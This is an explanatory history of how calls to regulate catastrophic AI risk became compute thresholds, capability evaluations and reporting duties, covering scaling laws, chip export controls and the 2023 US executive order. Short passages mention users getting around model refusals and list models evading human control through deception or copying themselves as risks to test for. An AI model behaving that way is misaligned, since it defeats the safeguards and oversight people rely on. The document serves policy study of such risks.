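# How calls to regulate AI became compute thresholds, evaluations and reporting duties, 2017–2026

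## The calls to regulate AI in 2017 and what a law needs in order to act

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI contributes to mass death or damage on a very large scale. Calls for governments to regulate AI because of this risk reached a wide public in 2017. By 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had laws related to this risk. These laws cannot act on a catastrophe that has not happened, so they rely on things that an official can count or read: how much computing power went into training a model, how the model performs in tests of dangerous abilities, and what its developer reports after something goes wrong. The people who called for regulation in 2017 mentioned almost none of these things, and turning their demands into laws was largely a matter of finding something specific that a rule could apply to.

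### What people asked for in 2017

In January 2017 AI researchers and others met at Asilomar, California, for a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. The conference led to the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 short statements signed by about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,300 other people. Most concern matters such as privacy, shared prosperity and the conduct of research, but a few are about catastrophe. Principle 21 calls for catastrophic risks and existential ones, which threaten humanity's survival, to be met with "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could quickly get out of hand. Principle 5 asks developers to cooperate so that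 nobody cuts corners on safety.

The principles are hard to disagree with, which is probably why so many people signed them, and it is also why they give a legislator so little to work with. A legislator would still have to decide who does the planning and whose estimate determines what is commensurate. Principle 22 comes closest to being usable because it at least picks out a class of systems, but an inspector would have to establish what a system was designed to do and then guess what "strict" means. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017), all from the institute, conceded in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* that "aspirational principles alone are not enough" unless someone puts them into practice, and left open whether government should do so.

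Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and had signed the principles, wanted government to regulate AI. On 15 July he told the National Governors Association, the body of US state governors, that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he argued that regulation normally follows a run of bad events, a public outcry and years of resistance from companies. He said society got through this with cars, aircraft, drugs and food because the harm fell on only some people, but a government that waits for the same sequence with AI will act too late. He also argued that a company that slows down alone loses to its rivals and faces complaints from its shareholders, so somebody has to slow all the companies together.

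John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked Musk what the governors should do and, according to Inverse, was told that the first step was to learn as much as possible. Musk's concrete proposal, which Aguirre and colleagues thought the press had overlooked, was a regulatory agency that would first seek to "gain insight into the status of AI activity" and then write rules for public safety. Doug Ducey of Arizona said he was surprised that anyone would suggest regulations "before we know what we are dealing with", according to Higgins in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*.

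Ducey's objection only partly applied, because Musk's agency would study AI before it made rules. But Musk had also said on the same stage that regulators should tell every team to pause and let them continue once convinced that it was safe. That was a much stronger proposal, roughly a form of licensing, and an open letter of March 2023 again demanded a pause. In early August 2017 Musk settled on the milder version. He told investors that insight is different from oversight and that he was not advocating a halt to AI development (quoted in Korosec, 2017, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*).

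### The four parts of a rule

A rule needs four parts to change anyone's behaviour. The regulated party is the person or company that has to comply. The trigger is the condition that brings that party under the rule. The duty is what the party must then do or avoid. The check is a way for somebody else to find out whether the party complied.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, mentions the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in any accessible part of a toy or other product for children of 12 and under. The regulated party is the company that makes or imports the product, and the trigger is that the product is for young children. The duty is to stay under the limit, and the check is a laboratory test. The trigger keeps the limit from outlawing car batteries, and the test means that compliance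 doesn't rest on the company's word alone.

By that standard, the principle on catastrophic risk contains only part of a duty, which is to plan for and mitigate risks in proportion. Musk's stronger proposal includes a party of sorts ("all the teams in the game") and a duty to pause. But he did not say which companies count as teams, what kind of project would trigger the pause, or what evidence would convince the regulator, and companies and officials would have fought over those points.

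A legislature often sets up an agency, gives it a purpose and leaves the details to people who have time to study them. This was a reasonable plan for a technology that few officials understood in 2017. But a plan to gain insight first and write rules later still requires some rules at the start. An agency can read published research without anyone's permission, but to learn what a company has not published, it has to oblige the company to tell it. Somebody must then decide which companies report, at what point and about what, and how the agency would notice a false or missing report.

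### What a rule is about and what it measures

The lead limit is meant to prevent damage to children's health. The laboratory measures the lead content of paint or plastic as a proxy, or stand-in, for that damage. Lead content is a good proxy because the link between lead and harm is well established and a product can be tested before any child falls ill.

In the toy rule, the number is part of the duty. Lawmakers also use proxies in triggers, which decide who comes under a rule. The Federal Reserve, for instance, scrutinizes US banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets, on the theory that trouble at a very large bank spreads. A bank with $249 billion is hardly safer than one with $251 billion. Bommasani and colleagues accept this as a drawback of all thresholds. Most risks vary continuously, but a threshold is a sharp cutoff, and it has to be set on something measurable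 even when the underlying risk is not.

In AI, the link between the proxy and the danger is unusually indirect. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as a proxy for the model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect proxy for the risk, and concludes that compute alone should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also calls compute imperfect, but finds it the most suitable metric available for a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

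Regulators settle for a proxy of a proxy mostly because a more faithful measure can be useless to the people who have to apply it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of AI companies, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of performance tests. That is close to what people mean by "frontier", but a company about to train a model cannot be sure whether the result will qualify, and the answer may change when a competitor releases something better. The paper acknowledges that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why regulators tend to use computing power, revenue or spending.

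A proxy is more usable if a company can know its value before acting, the measure is simple enough that people agree on how to take it, and outsiders can verify it. A developer can estimate training compute while drawing up the budget, but it gets test results only once a model exists and learns about effects on society only after release. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, it makes little sense to impose rules about the handling of training data on a company that discovers after release that the rules covered it. If people don't agree on how to take the measure, they argue about the method instead of complying. When an earlier AI policy in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, widespread inaction followed.

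The same three tests are now law in California. SB 53, the state's 2025 disclosure law, defines which models and developers it covers and requires the California Department of Technology to review those definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition will apply to them, how complex the determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. It must also consider comparable federal and international thresholds, and comments from academics, industry and others. The statute does not list how well a definition predicts harm as a factor, and the closest provision is a general instruction that the definitions should keep up with the science and continue to cover frontier models.

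That omission may be deliberate, because the criteria conflict with accuracy. The more closely a measure tracks actual harm, the later anyone knows its value. A regulator therefore has to either accept a cruder measure to get early warning or wait for good evidence of danger, which Musk said a government could not safely do.

### Researchers begin to fill the gap

By 2020, three years after Asilomar, more than 80 AI organisations had published principles, but outsiders often could not tell whether a company kept to its own. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by 59 authors from OpenAI, Google, universities and think tanks, addressed this problem. Like Musk, Brundage and colleagues used the example of aircraft, arguing that passengers trust an airliner because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind it, much more than because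 of the manufacturer's publicity about safety. They wanted AI developers to make *verifiable claims*, statements definite enough for evidence to count for or against them, and offered ten recommendations for producing that evidence, three of which anticipate later law.

One was third-party auditing, in which an independent auditor would get privileged and secure access to a company's private information and assess whether its claims about safety, security, privacy or fairness were accurate. This would protect trade secrets, because the public would not need to see what the auditor sees. The report acknowledged that nobody had established techniques or best practices for auditing AI systems. The audited companies, the industry's large firms or taxpayers would have to pay for the audits, and it was unclear whether licensing auditors was feasible across such a varied field. The report therefore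 recommended only a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits.

Another was the sharing of incidents, meaning cases in which an AI system behaves in an undesired or unexpected way that causes harm or could have caused it. Brundage and colleagues saw an incentive problem, because a company that publishes its own failure bears the embarrassment while everyone who learns from it benefits. They suggested a trusted neutral body that would collect reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names. At the time, the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group, was building an incident database from public information, with volunteers and contractors gathering the cases by hand. A mandatory system has to specify which events count, what a report contains, who must file it and who receives it. The 2020 report specified none of these and said of government requirements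 only that experience with voluntary sharing might one day inform them.

The remaining one was the measurement of compute. Developers sometimes reported in their papers how much computing they had used, but there was no standard way to count it. Chips can carry out operations at different levels of numerical precision, projects mix different kinds of hardware, and a team may start from a model someone else has trained. The report recommended that one or more AI labs account for a single project in great detail and say whether others could adopt the method. The purpose was to make claims about resources comparable and checkable. Lawmakers later used the amount of compute to decide which developers had extra duties, but the report did not propose this.

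In the terms of the toy example, the 2020 report was mostly about checks. The regulated party was whichever developer volunteered, and there was no trigger. This is not very surprising, since the lead author and several co-authors worked at OpenAI, but the report said that private auditing should complement government regulation, not replace it.

One of the OpenAI contributors, Jack Clark, had moved to the AI company Anthropic by the following year, when he and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). They argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI and should build the capacity to collect it themselves. They used face recognition as an example. In 2018 researchers on a project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed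 unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and documented large differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do this kind of testing continuously and for many more kinds of AI.

They wrote far more about bias, competitiveness and research funding than about catastrophe, but a short passage on early warning contains much of the later reasoning behind compute thresholds. They noted that a language model's potential for impact, good or bad, is directly related to the computing power used to develop it. A government that monitors where large amounts of compute are in use could therefore learn early who is likely to build highly capable systems. This gives officials a reason to track compute,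 which Brundage and colleagues had only wanted to measure properly.

It is less clear how the official would get the number. The paper's method was to estimate it from publications. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark said they did not envisage governments seeking more access to company information than an ordinary customer could expect, although elsewhere they allowed that companies might privately share information about emerging security threats. A government within those limits can test products on sale, but it has no reliable way to learn about models that a company is still training or uses only in-house, and early warning is mostly about such models. Whittlestone and Clark also did not settle whether a team in an existing agency or an entirely new department should do the measuring, and they warned that a measurement body could easily end up disconnected from the officials who make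 decisions.

They predicted that without such capacity, governments would be caught out by new systems and would legislate in a hurry, with poor information. Five years later, governments' lack of information was still a concern. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. It warns that a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. The proposal has the same aim as Musk's call for "insight", but it specifies what must be reported.

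The laws of the 2020s adopted versions of the same items. A *compute threshold* puts extra duties on the developer of any model whose training took more than a stated number of operations. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. It is a more direct measure of danger than compute, but it can't be run until there is a model to test. *Incident reporting* requires a developer to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. It is the most direct measure of the three, but it provides information only after the event.

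## How training compute became a quantity that governments could count

Researchers at OpenAI had been making rough counts of compute for two years when Brundage and colleagues asked in 2020 for a standard way to count it. The OpenAI researchers wanted to see how fast AI was growing, and their work had little to do with regulation. By 2022 other researchers had connected the count to what models can do. A few had also pointed out that a government can find and control the machines that do the computing, and the US government acted on the machines before it acted on the count.

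### The first counts

OpenAI's May 2018 blog post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually cited as *AI and Compute*, estimated how much computing had gone into training 15 well-known AI systems. In it, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote that algorithms and data are difficult to track but that compute is "unusually quantifiable". They counted the total operations used to train one model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because they thought this total was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models were.

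Amodei and Hernandez estimated training compute in two ways. If a research paper described its network in enough detail, they counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. If it did not, they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, then took a third of the result because, in their experience, graphics chips did useful work at roughly a third of their rated speed. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the current boom, was trained on two graphics chips for between five and six days. The hardware method gives about 5 × 10^17 operations, which is within 10 per cent of the direct count. They aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which would be loose for a legal limit but was good enough for a quantity growing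 so fast.

According to OpenAI (2018), the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. (The original version gave 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018).) Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing performance doubles about every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase. The growth came partly from better chips, but mostly from researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and their employers being willing to pay for them. Amodei and Hernandez concluded that work on safety and malicious use should start at once, but they did not propose regulating anyone based on how much compute they used. A later addendum suggested more public funding for academic research.

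### Why compute came to stand for ability

Measuring the inputs to a model is of little use to a regulator unless they indicate something about the resulting model. The evidence for that link came from language models. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its *loss* measures how bad its predictions are. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with anywhere from fewer than a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the model's size, the amount of text and the compute. The network's shape, such as whether it was deep or wide, made little difference if its total size stayed the same.

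Loss follows a power law in training compute, C, and is proportional to C^−0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about 11 per cent. That is a small gain for the money spent, but it is very regular. A company could therefore train some small models, fit a line to the results and estimate how well a far larger model would predict text before paying for it. OpenAI did this with its large language model GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, credits Kaplan and McCandlish in its list of contributions with predicting that a giant model would keep improving and with using scaling laws to guide decisions about its size and data. If developers could plan on that basis, a government could reasonably expect an unusually large training run to produce an unusually able model.

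The inference has weak points. Scaling laws are curves that researchers fitted to experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes them as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem because different experiments give different slopes. Loss also doesn't directly measure the things regulators worry about. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but they note that performance on a particular task can jump suddenly while loss declines smoothly. Researchers disagree about how far such jumps result from how tests are scored. Either way, no scaling law gives the loss at which a model can help design a pathogen.

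### Six operations per parameter per token

Kaplan and colleagues also supplied the arithmetic that makes training compute easy to estimate. To process one token, a model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. In training, the computer must then work backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about twice as many operations again. Two plus four gives six, so

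C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and its training used 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives a total of 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations, based on the exact parameter count of 174.6 billion. The calculation leaves out the operations used for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to each other. These typically account for less than 10 per cent of the total.

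The formula is still in general use in 2026, but its users must decide what to count. Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. *UberWeb* (2026), a training-data paper that estimates compute for many open models, counts only the active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time, so its 17 trillion training tokens come to 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10^25, some thirty times more. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from how good they were, requires a separate calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts eight or ten operations per parameter for each generated token in the method it studies, because the model has to generate an answer before learning from it. A law that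 refers to "training compute" without further definition leaves these choices to the developer.

The formula also means that a developer with a fixed amount of compute must trade model size against the amount of training text. Kaplan and colleagues favoured size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Several large models that followed were trained on about 300 billion tokens, almost regardless of size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes adjustments to the model smaller as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less text look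 worse than it was.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the two at 5.6 × 10^23 and 5.5 × 10^23 operations, so a compute threshold would have treated them alike even though Chinchilla was clearly more capable. The result is evidence that compute is not a precise measure of ability, and some later models showed a much larger gap between the two.

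But the same result is a stronger argument against counting parameters, the obvious alternative. A rule based on model size would have scored Gopher four times as high as the model that beat it. The problem has since become more extreme. Hoffmann's ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately go far beyond it because a small model with a lot of training is cheap to run. *UberWeb* lists a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. It has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, but training it took 3.7 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than training GPT-3 did.

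### How fast the number grows

Anyone who sets a fixed threshold needs to know how soon ordinary models will reach it. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months was based on few systems. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with Moore's law. After 2010, it doubled about every six months. They also saw a separate group of very large models from big companies, starting in late 2015 with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo. Training compute for this group began two to three orders of magnitude above the rest and doubled about every ten months.

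Sevilla and colleagues argued that their findings differed from OpenAI's figure because Amodei and Hernandez had too few systems to tell very large models apart from the rest, and so drew one steep line through both groups. An analysis by Alex Lyzhov had made the opposite error and found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues were not confident about their own division. They chose by intuition which systems counted as very large, and the trend for that group rested on 16 systems, with a plausible doubling time of about 8 to 17 months.

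These differences affect how soon a legal threshold would apply. If a legislature sets its threshold at ten times the largest existing training run, developers reach it in about 11 months with a doubling time of 3.4 months, in 20 months with a doubling time of six months, and in nearly three years with a doubling time of ten months. The same threshold can therefore apply routinely within a year or remain out of reach for several, depending on a trend that careful researchers measured quite differently within four years.

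Sastry and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubles only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth in training compute came from developers buying more chips. In 2018 OpenAI thought that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and by 2024 training a frontier system often cost tens of millions. A high compute threshold is therefore also a rough spending threshold, and it leaves out universities and small companies without naming them.

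### Chips as a point of control

Two months before OpenAI's post, Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, had approached compute through the hardware. His paper *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) examined who designs chips, who makes them and which countries they pass through. He thought that efforts to shape the norms of AI developers, such as the Asilomar principles, would become harder to enforce as more people were able to use the technology. Software and data are easy to move, but hardware production is more centralised and easier to monitor, so he called it "one tangible point of control". He mostly had existing instruments in mind, such as export controls, trade policy and support for domestic chipmakers.

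Hwang also warned that this opportunity might not last. Better methods for learning from a few examples, or for reusing in one field what a model has learned in another, could reduce the need for computing power. Restrictions might encourage that research, because people who fear losing access to chips have a reason to learn to do without them.

Sastry and colleagues, who credit Hwang as one of the first to see the importance of compute, gave the argument its standard form in 2024. They said that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable (its owner can keep others from using it), quantifiable, and the product of very few suppliers. They rated it against the other ingredients of AI and against a finished model:

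| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The "compute" in the first column means chips and the data centres that hold them. A training run uses those chips for a few weeks or months to produce a model. The laws of the 2020s mostly concern training runs, so the points in the first column may not all apply to those laws.

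Large data centres are easy to detect because they use a lot of power, can cost billions of dollars, need permits and usually show up in satellite images. A cluster of 20,000 of the leading chips of 2023 draws more than 25 megawatts. Outsiders have much more trouble telling what the machines are doing, since most data centres also handle work unrelated to AI. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) estimates, partly from figures that OpenAI supplied, that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. The 25-megawatt cluster would use that much in a little over two days, whatever it was running. When training ends, so does its electricity use, leaving only the file that contains the trained model.

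The owner of a chip can shut out a user by disconnecting it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. A cloud company or a government can therefore stop a training run in progress, but they lose most of that power once training ends. A company can keep its trained model private, which is presumably why trained models get a "medium" rating, but thieves can copy the file, and nobody can recall it after publication. Sastry and colleagues add that running one copy takes so little compute that officials could not realistically find every copy. They give this as a main reason to regulate development as well as use.

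Training runs are much easier to quantify. The developer knows N and D and can calculate the compute from them. An outsider without those figures has to use OpenAI's second method and estimate from chips and time, which can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Sastry and colleagues note that measures of training compute are "not yet fully standardized". Still, a regulator that knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can calculate the maximum compute for any training run and compare it with what the company reported.

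The strongest argument for regulating AI through chips is that they have few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Sastry and colleagues also rate trained models "high" on supplier concentration, because only some tens of organisations worked on frontier AI. But those organisations are few largely because the chips are expensive, so this concentration partly reflects the chip market, and cheaper training would reduce it.

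Governments rely mostly on the developer's own figures to measure the compute used in a training run. They can see the data centre without help, but they usually need the developer or the cloud provider to tell them what happened inside. This is why compute thresholds in law come with a duty to report.

### The people who developed the idea

A small group of people produced most of this research, and many of them worked for the companies it would affect. Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's first counts and the scaling-law paper, and led the work on GPT-3. Girish Sastry of OpenAI was the lead author of the 2019 addendum to those counts and of the 2024 report. Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, worked on both the 2022 paper on compute trends and the 2024 report. Jaime Sevilla, at the University of Aberdeen, thanked Sastry, Hernandez and Jack Clark for their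 help with the trends paper. The 2024 report had 19 authors, 13 of whom had posts at OpenAI, GovAI or the University of Cambridge.

This work would have been hard to do without the AI companies, which had the data and the money for experiments on that scale. Their involvement raises the question of whether they chose a measure that suited them. They probably did not choose it to escape regulation, since compute thresholds fall first on whoever runs the largest training runs, which in those years included OpenAI. A more plausible worry, which Sastry and colleagues report as an objection to compute-based licensing, is that established companies could bear the cost of such rules more easily than newcomers and might come to influence the regulator. Sastry and colleagues also say that they differed considerably over which policies were desirable and did not speak for their employers.

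### The chip controls of October 2022

US officials concerned about China's military set the first hard numeric limits aimed at AI hardware. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send certain chips to China, and exporters could expect a refusal in most cases. Its stated purpose was to restrict China's access to advanced computing for nuclear weapons development, intelligence and surveillance. Export law already required a licence for some microprocessors that could perform 5 billion operations per second or more. The new limits were far higher, at the level of the chips used to train large AI models.

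The rule covered chips that met two conditions. A chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked with, had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performed 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers was exactly at that limit, as was one that performed 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by the length in bits prevented manufacturers from escaping the rule by quoting the speed at a different precision. The bureau used the highest speed given in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

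The export rule is drafted much like a limit on lead in toys. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on two published numbers and the destination, so nobody has to decide what counts as AI. When asked which parameters of AI the department had considered, Kendler (2022) answered in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the controls were "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence". The part of the rule on supercomputers was harder to apply. It defined a supercomputer by its speed within a space of 41,600 cubic feet, and Kendler advised companies that knew a customer's computing speed but not its floor space to ask the bureau for guidance.

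The chip limit restricts speed, measured in operations per second, whereas training compute is a total number of operations. A chip at the 2022 limit, working at the one-third efficiency that OpenAI assumed, would need about 100 years to perform the operations used to train GPT-3. A thousand such chips would need about five weeks. Somebody with slower chips can reach the same total by using more of them or running them for longer, although chips that exchange data slowly are harder to combine, which helps explain the first condition. The limit therefore makes large training runs in China more expensive and difficult without forbidding a run of any particular size. It also applies to chips that will never be used to train an AI model.

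Manufacturers can design to a published number, and a chip just below it may be almost as useful. The bureau extended its 2022 controls a year later, saying this was necessary to cover chips that fell under the limits but could still train advanced AI with military applications. Export Compliance Daily reported that the revised rule covered chips scoring 2,400, and in some cases 1,600, if they also had enough performance for their size. Sastry and colleagues mention serious doubts about how well the government targeted and enforced the controls. They also mention a worry that the controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, although others replied that China had begun those efforts long before.

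A limit on training runs avoids some of these problems because it applies to the model, regardless of which chips were used or how fast the cluster was. It also covers developers in California as well as buyers abroad. But officials cannot find a training run's total in a chip's product specifications, so the US government had to require developers to disclose it. An executive order did so in October 2023 for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, roughly 300 times the figure for GPT-3.

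## The 2023 US executive order and its reporting threshold

Three months before President Joe Biden signed the order, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave 10^26 operations as an example of where a government might set a threshold. Its 24 authors came from AI companies (including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft), universities, think tanks and a law firm. The paper dealt with highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. The order adopted most of the paper's account of the danger but only part of its proposed remedy.

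### Three problems and three building blocks

Anderljung and colleagues began with the *unexpected capabilities problem*, which is that a model may have dangerous abilities nobody predicted or noticed. Nobody can test for everything a general model might do. Users also get more out of a model after release, for instance by telling it to reason step by step, connecting it to other software or training it further, so a single round of tests before release is not enough.

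The *deployment safety problem* is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. The *proliferation problem* is that models spread quickly. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights, or parameters, of its LLaMA model in February 2023, people posted them on public websites within a week. Together, these problems mean a developer could release a dangerous model, or have it stolen, before anyone knew it was dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted regulation to start while a model was still in development.

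Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks. Experts and government bodies would develop safety standards, regulators would see what developers were doing through reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection, and some mechanism would make developers comply. The compliance options ranged from voluntary certification, through a regulator with the power to fine, to a licence for releasing a model and perhaps for training one. Licensing at the development stage has precedents, such as the special certificate that experimental aircraft in the US need before anyone may test them. But they thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive, and they worried that it would concentrate power in the companies that held licences.

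Toner and Fist, of two Washington think tanks, ran workshops on AI regulation in the summer of 2023 and concluded that improving the government's visibility into AI development was "shovel-ready", while licences and mandatory tests were not. Experts had not agreed on a set of tests that a law could require, agencies had few people who understood the technology, and heavy duties would encourage developers to build systems that fell outside the rules.

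### What the order required

Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023 and printed in the Federal Register (2023), dealt with what it called *dual-use foundation models*. It defined these as general models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. All three examples resemble items on Anderljung and colleagues' list, which also included personalised disinformation. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which makes sense if safeguards are unreliable.

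Section 4.1 began work on standards by giving NIST, the government's standards institute, 270 days to write guidelines, including some for *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous or unwanted behaviour out of a model. Section 4.2 addressed visibility through the reporting duties. The order did not address the third building block for these models, since it set no safety standard that a model had to meet and required no licence.

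The Commerce Department was to decide which models and computing clusters the duties covered, and to update its criteria regularly. Until it set those criteria, three thresholds in the order applied. The first covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations counted, a developer could not avoid the threshold by doing the arithmetic in whole numbers. Unlike the 2022 chip rule, the order did not weight operations by the length of the numbers, so an 8-bit operation counted the same as a 16-bit one.

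The second threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, was 10^23 operations. This was a thousand times lower than the first and about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. Anderljung and colleagues had left narrow models out of their proposal because a developer who builds a model to make pathogens more virulent can foresee the harm, and more targeted rules would suit that case better. The order gave no reason for its figure, but the drafters presumably thought that a specialised model could become dangerous with much less compute. At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, already exceeded the threshold. This protein model, which Chinese researchers had described that July, had 100 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, which comes to 6 × 10^23 operations by the 6ND formula. Its developers would not have had to report it, because the duty applied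 to US companies.

The third threshold applied to hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster in a single data centre, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, had to report its existence, location and total computing power. At full speed, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or just under 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. At a more realistic 40 per cent efficiency, it would take 29 days. The threshold therefore roughly covered anyone who could complete a reportable training run within a month. Officials could also check developers' reports against the capacity figures.

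Companies that were developing a covered model, or showed an intent to, had to tell the government about three things on a continuing basis:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

Until NIST's guidelines were ready, companies had to report any test results they had on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of the model to influence events, and the model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require them to run these tests.

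The order also did not specify what would happen if the results were bad. Helen Toner called this "totally unclear" in Henshall's *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023). Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to block a model with bad results or even order its deletion. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, thought that using the same legal authority to do this would be a stretch.

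### Why the order relied on the Defense Production Act

That authority was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information from companies. Congress had passed no AI law that could support a reporting duty, so the White House had to use an existing one. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, had suggested the act to a Senate subcommittee in April (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). He wanted companies to report large clusters, training runs and models under it.

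Blanchard called the use of the act to compel disclosure "very aggressive" and open to challenge in court. He doubted that anyone would sue, though, because nearly all the companies concerned were already working with the government voluntarily. Seven of them had made safety commitments to the White House that July. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security and Public Safety* also warned that courts might strike down this use of the act or that the next administration might drop the reporting rules. It added that the Commerce bureau receiving the reports lacked the resources to coordinate a response to them.

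### Where 10^26 came from

Matheny's testimony contains an early version of the order's threshold. He suggested that companies report training runs of more than 10^27 "bit operations", a unit he did not define. If he meant operations multiplied by the numbers' bit length, as in the chip rule, his threshold would be about 6 × 10^25 operations for 16-bit arithmetic and 1.25 × 10^26 for 8-bit, which is close to the figure in the order.

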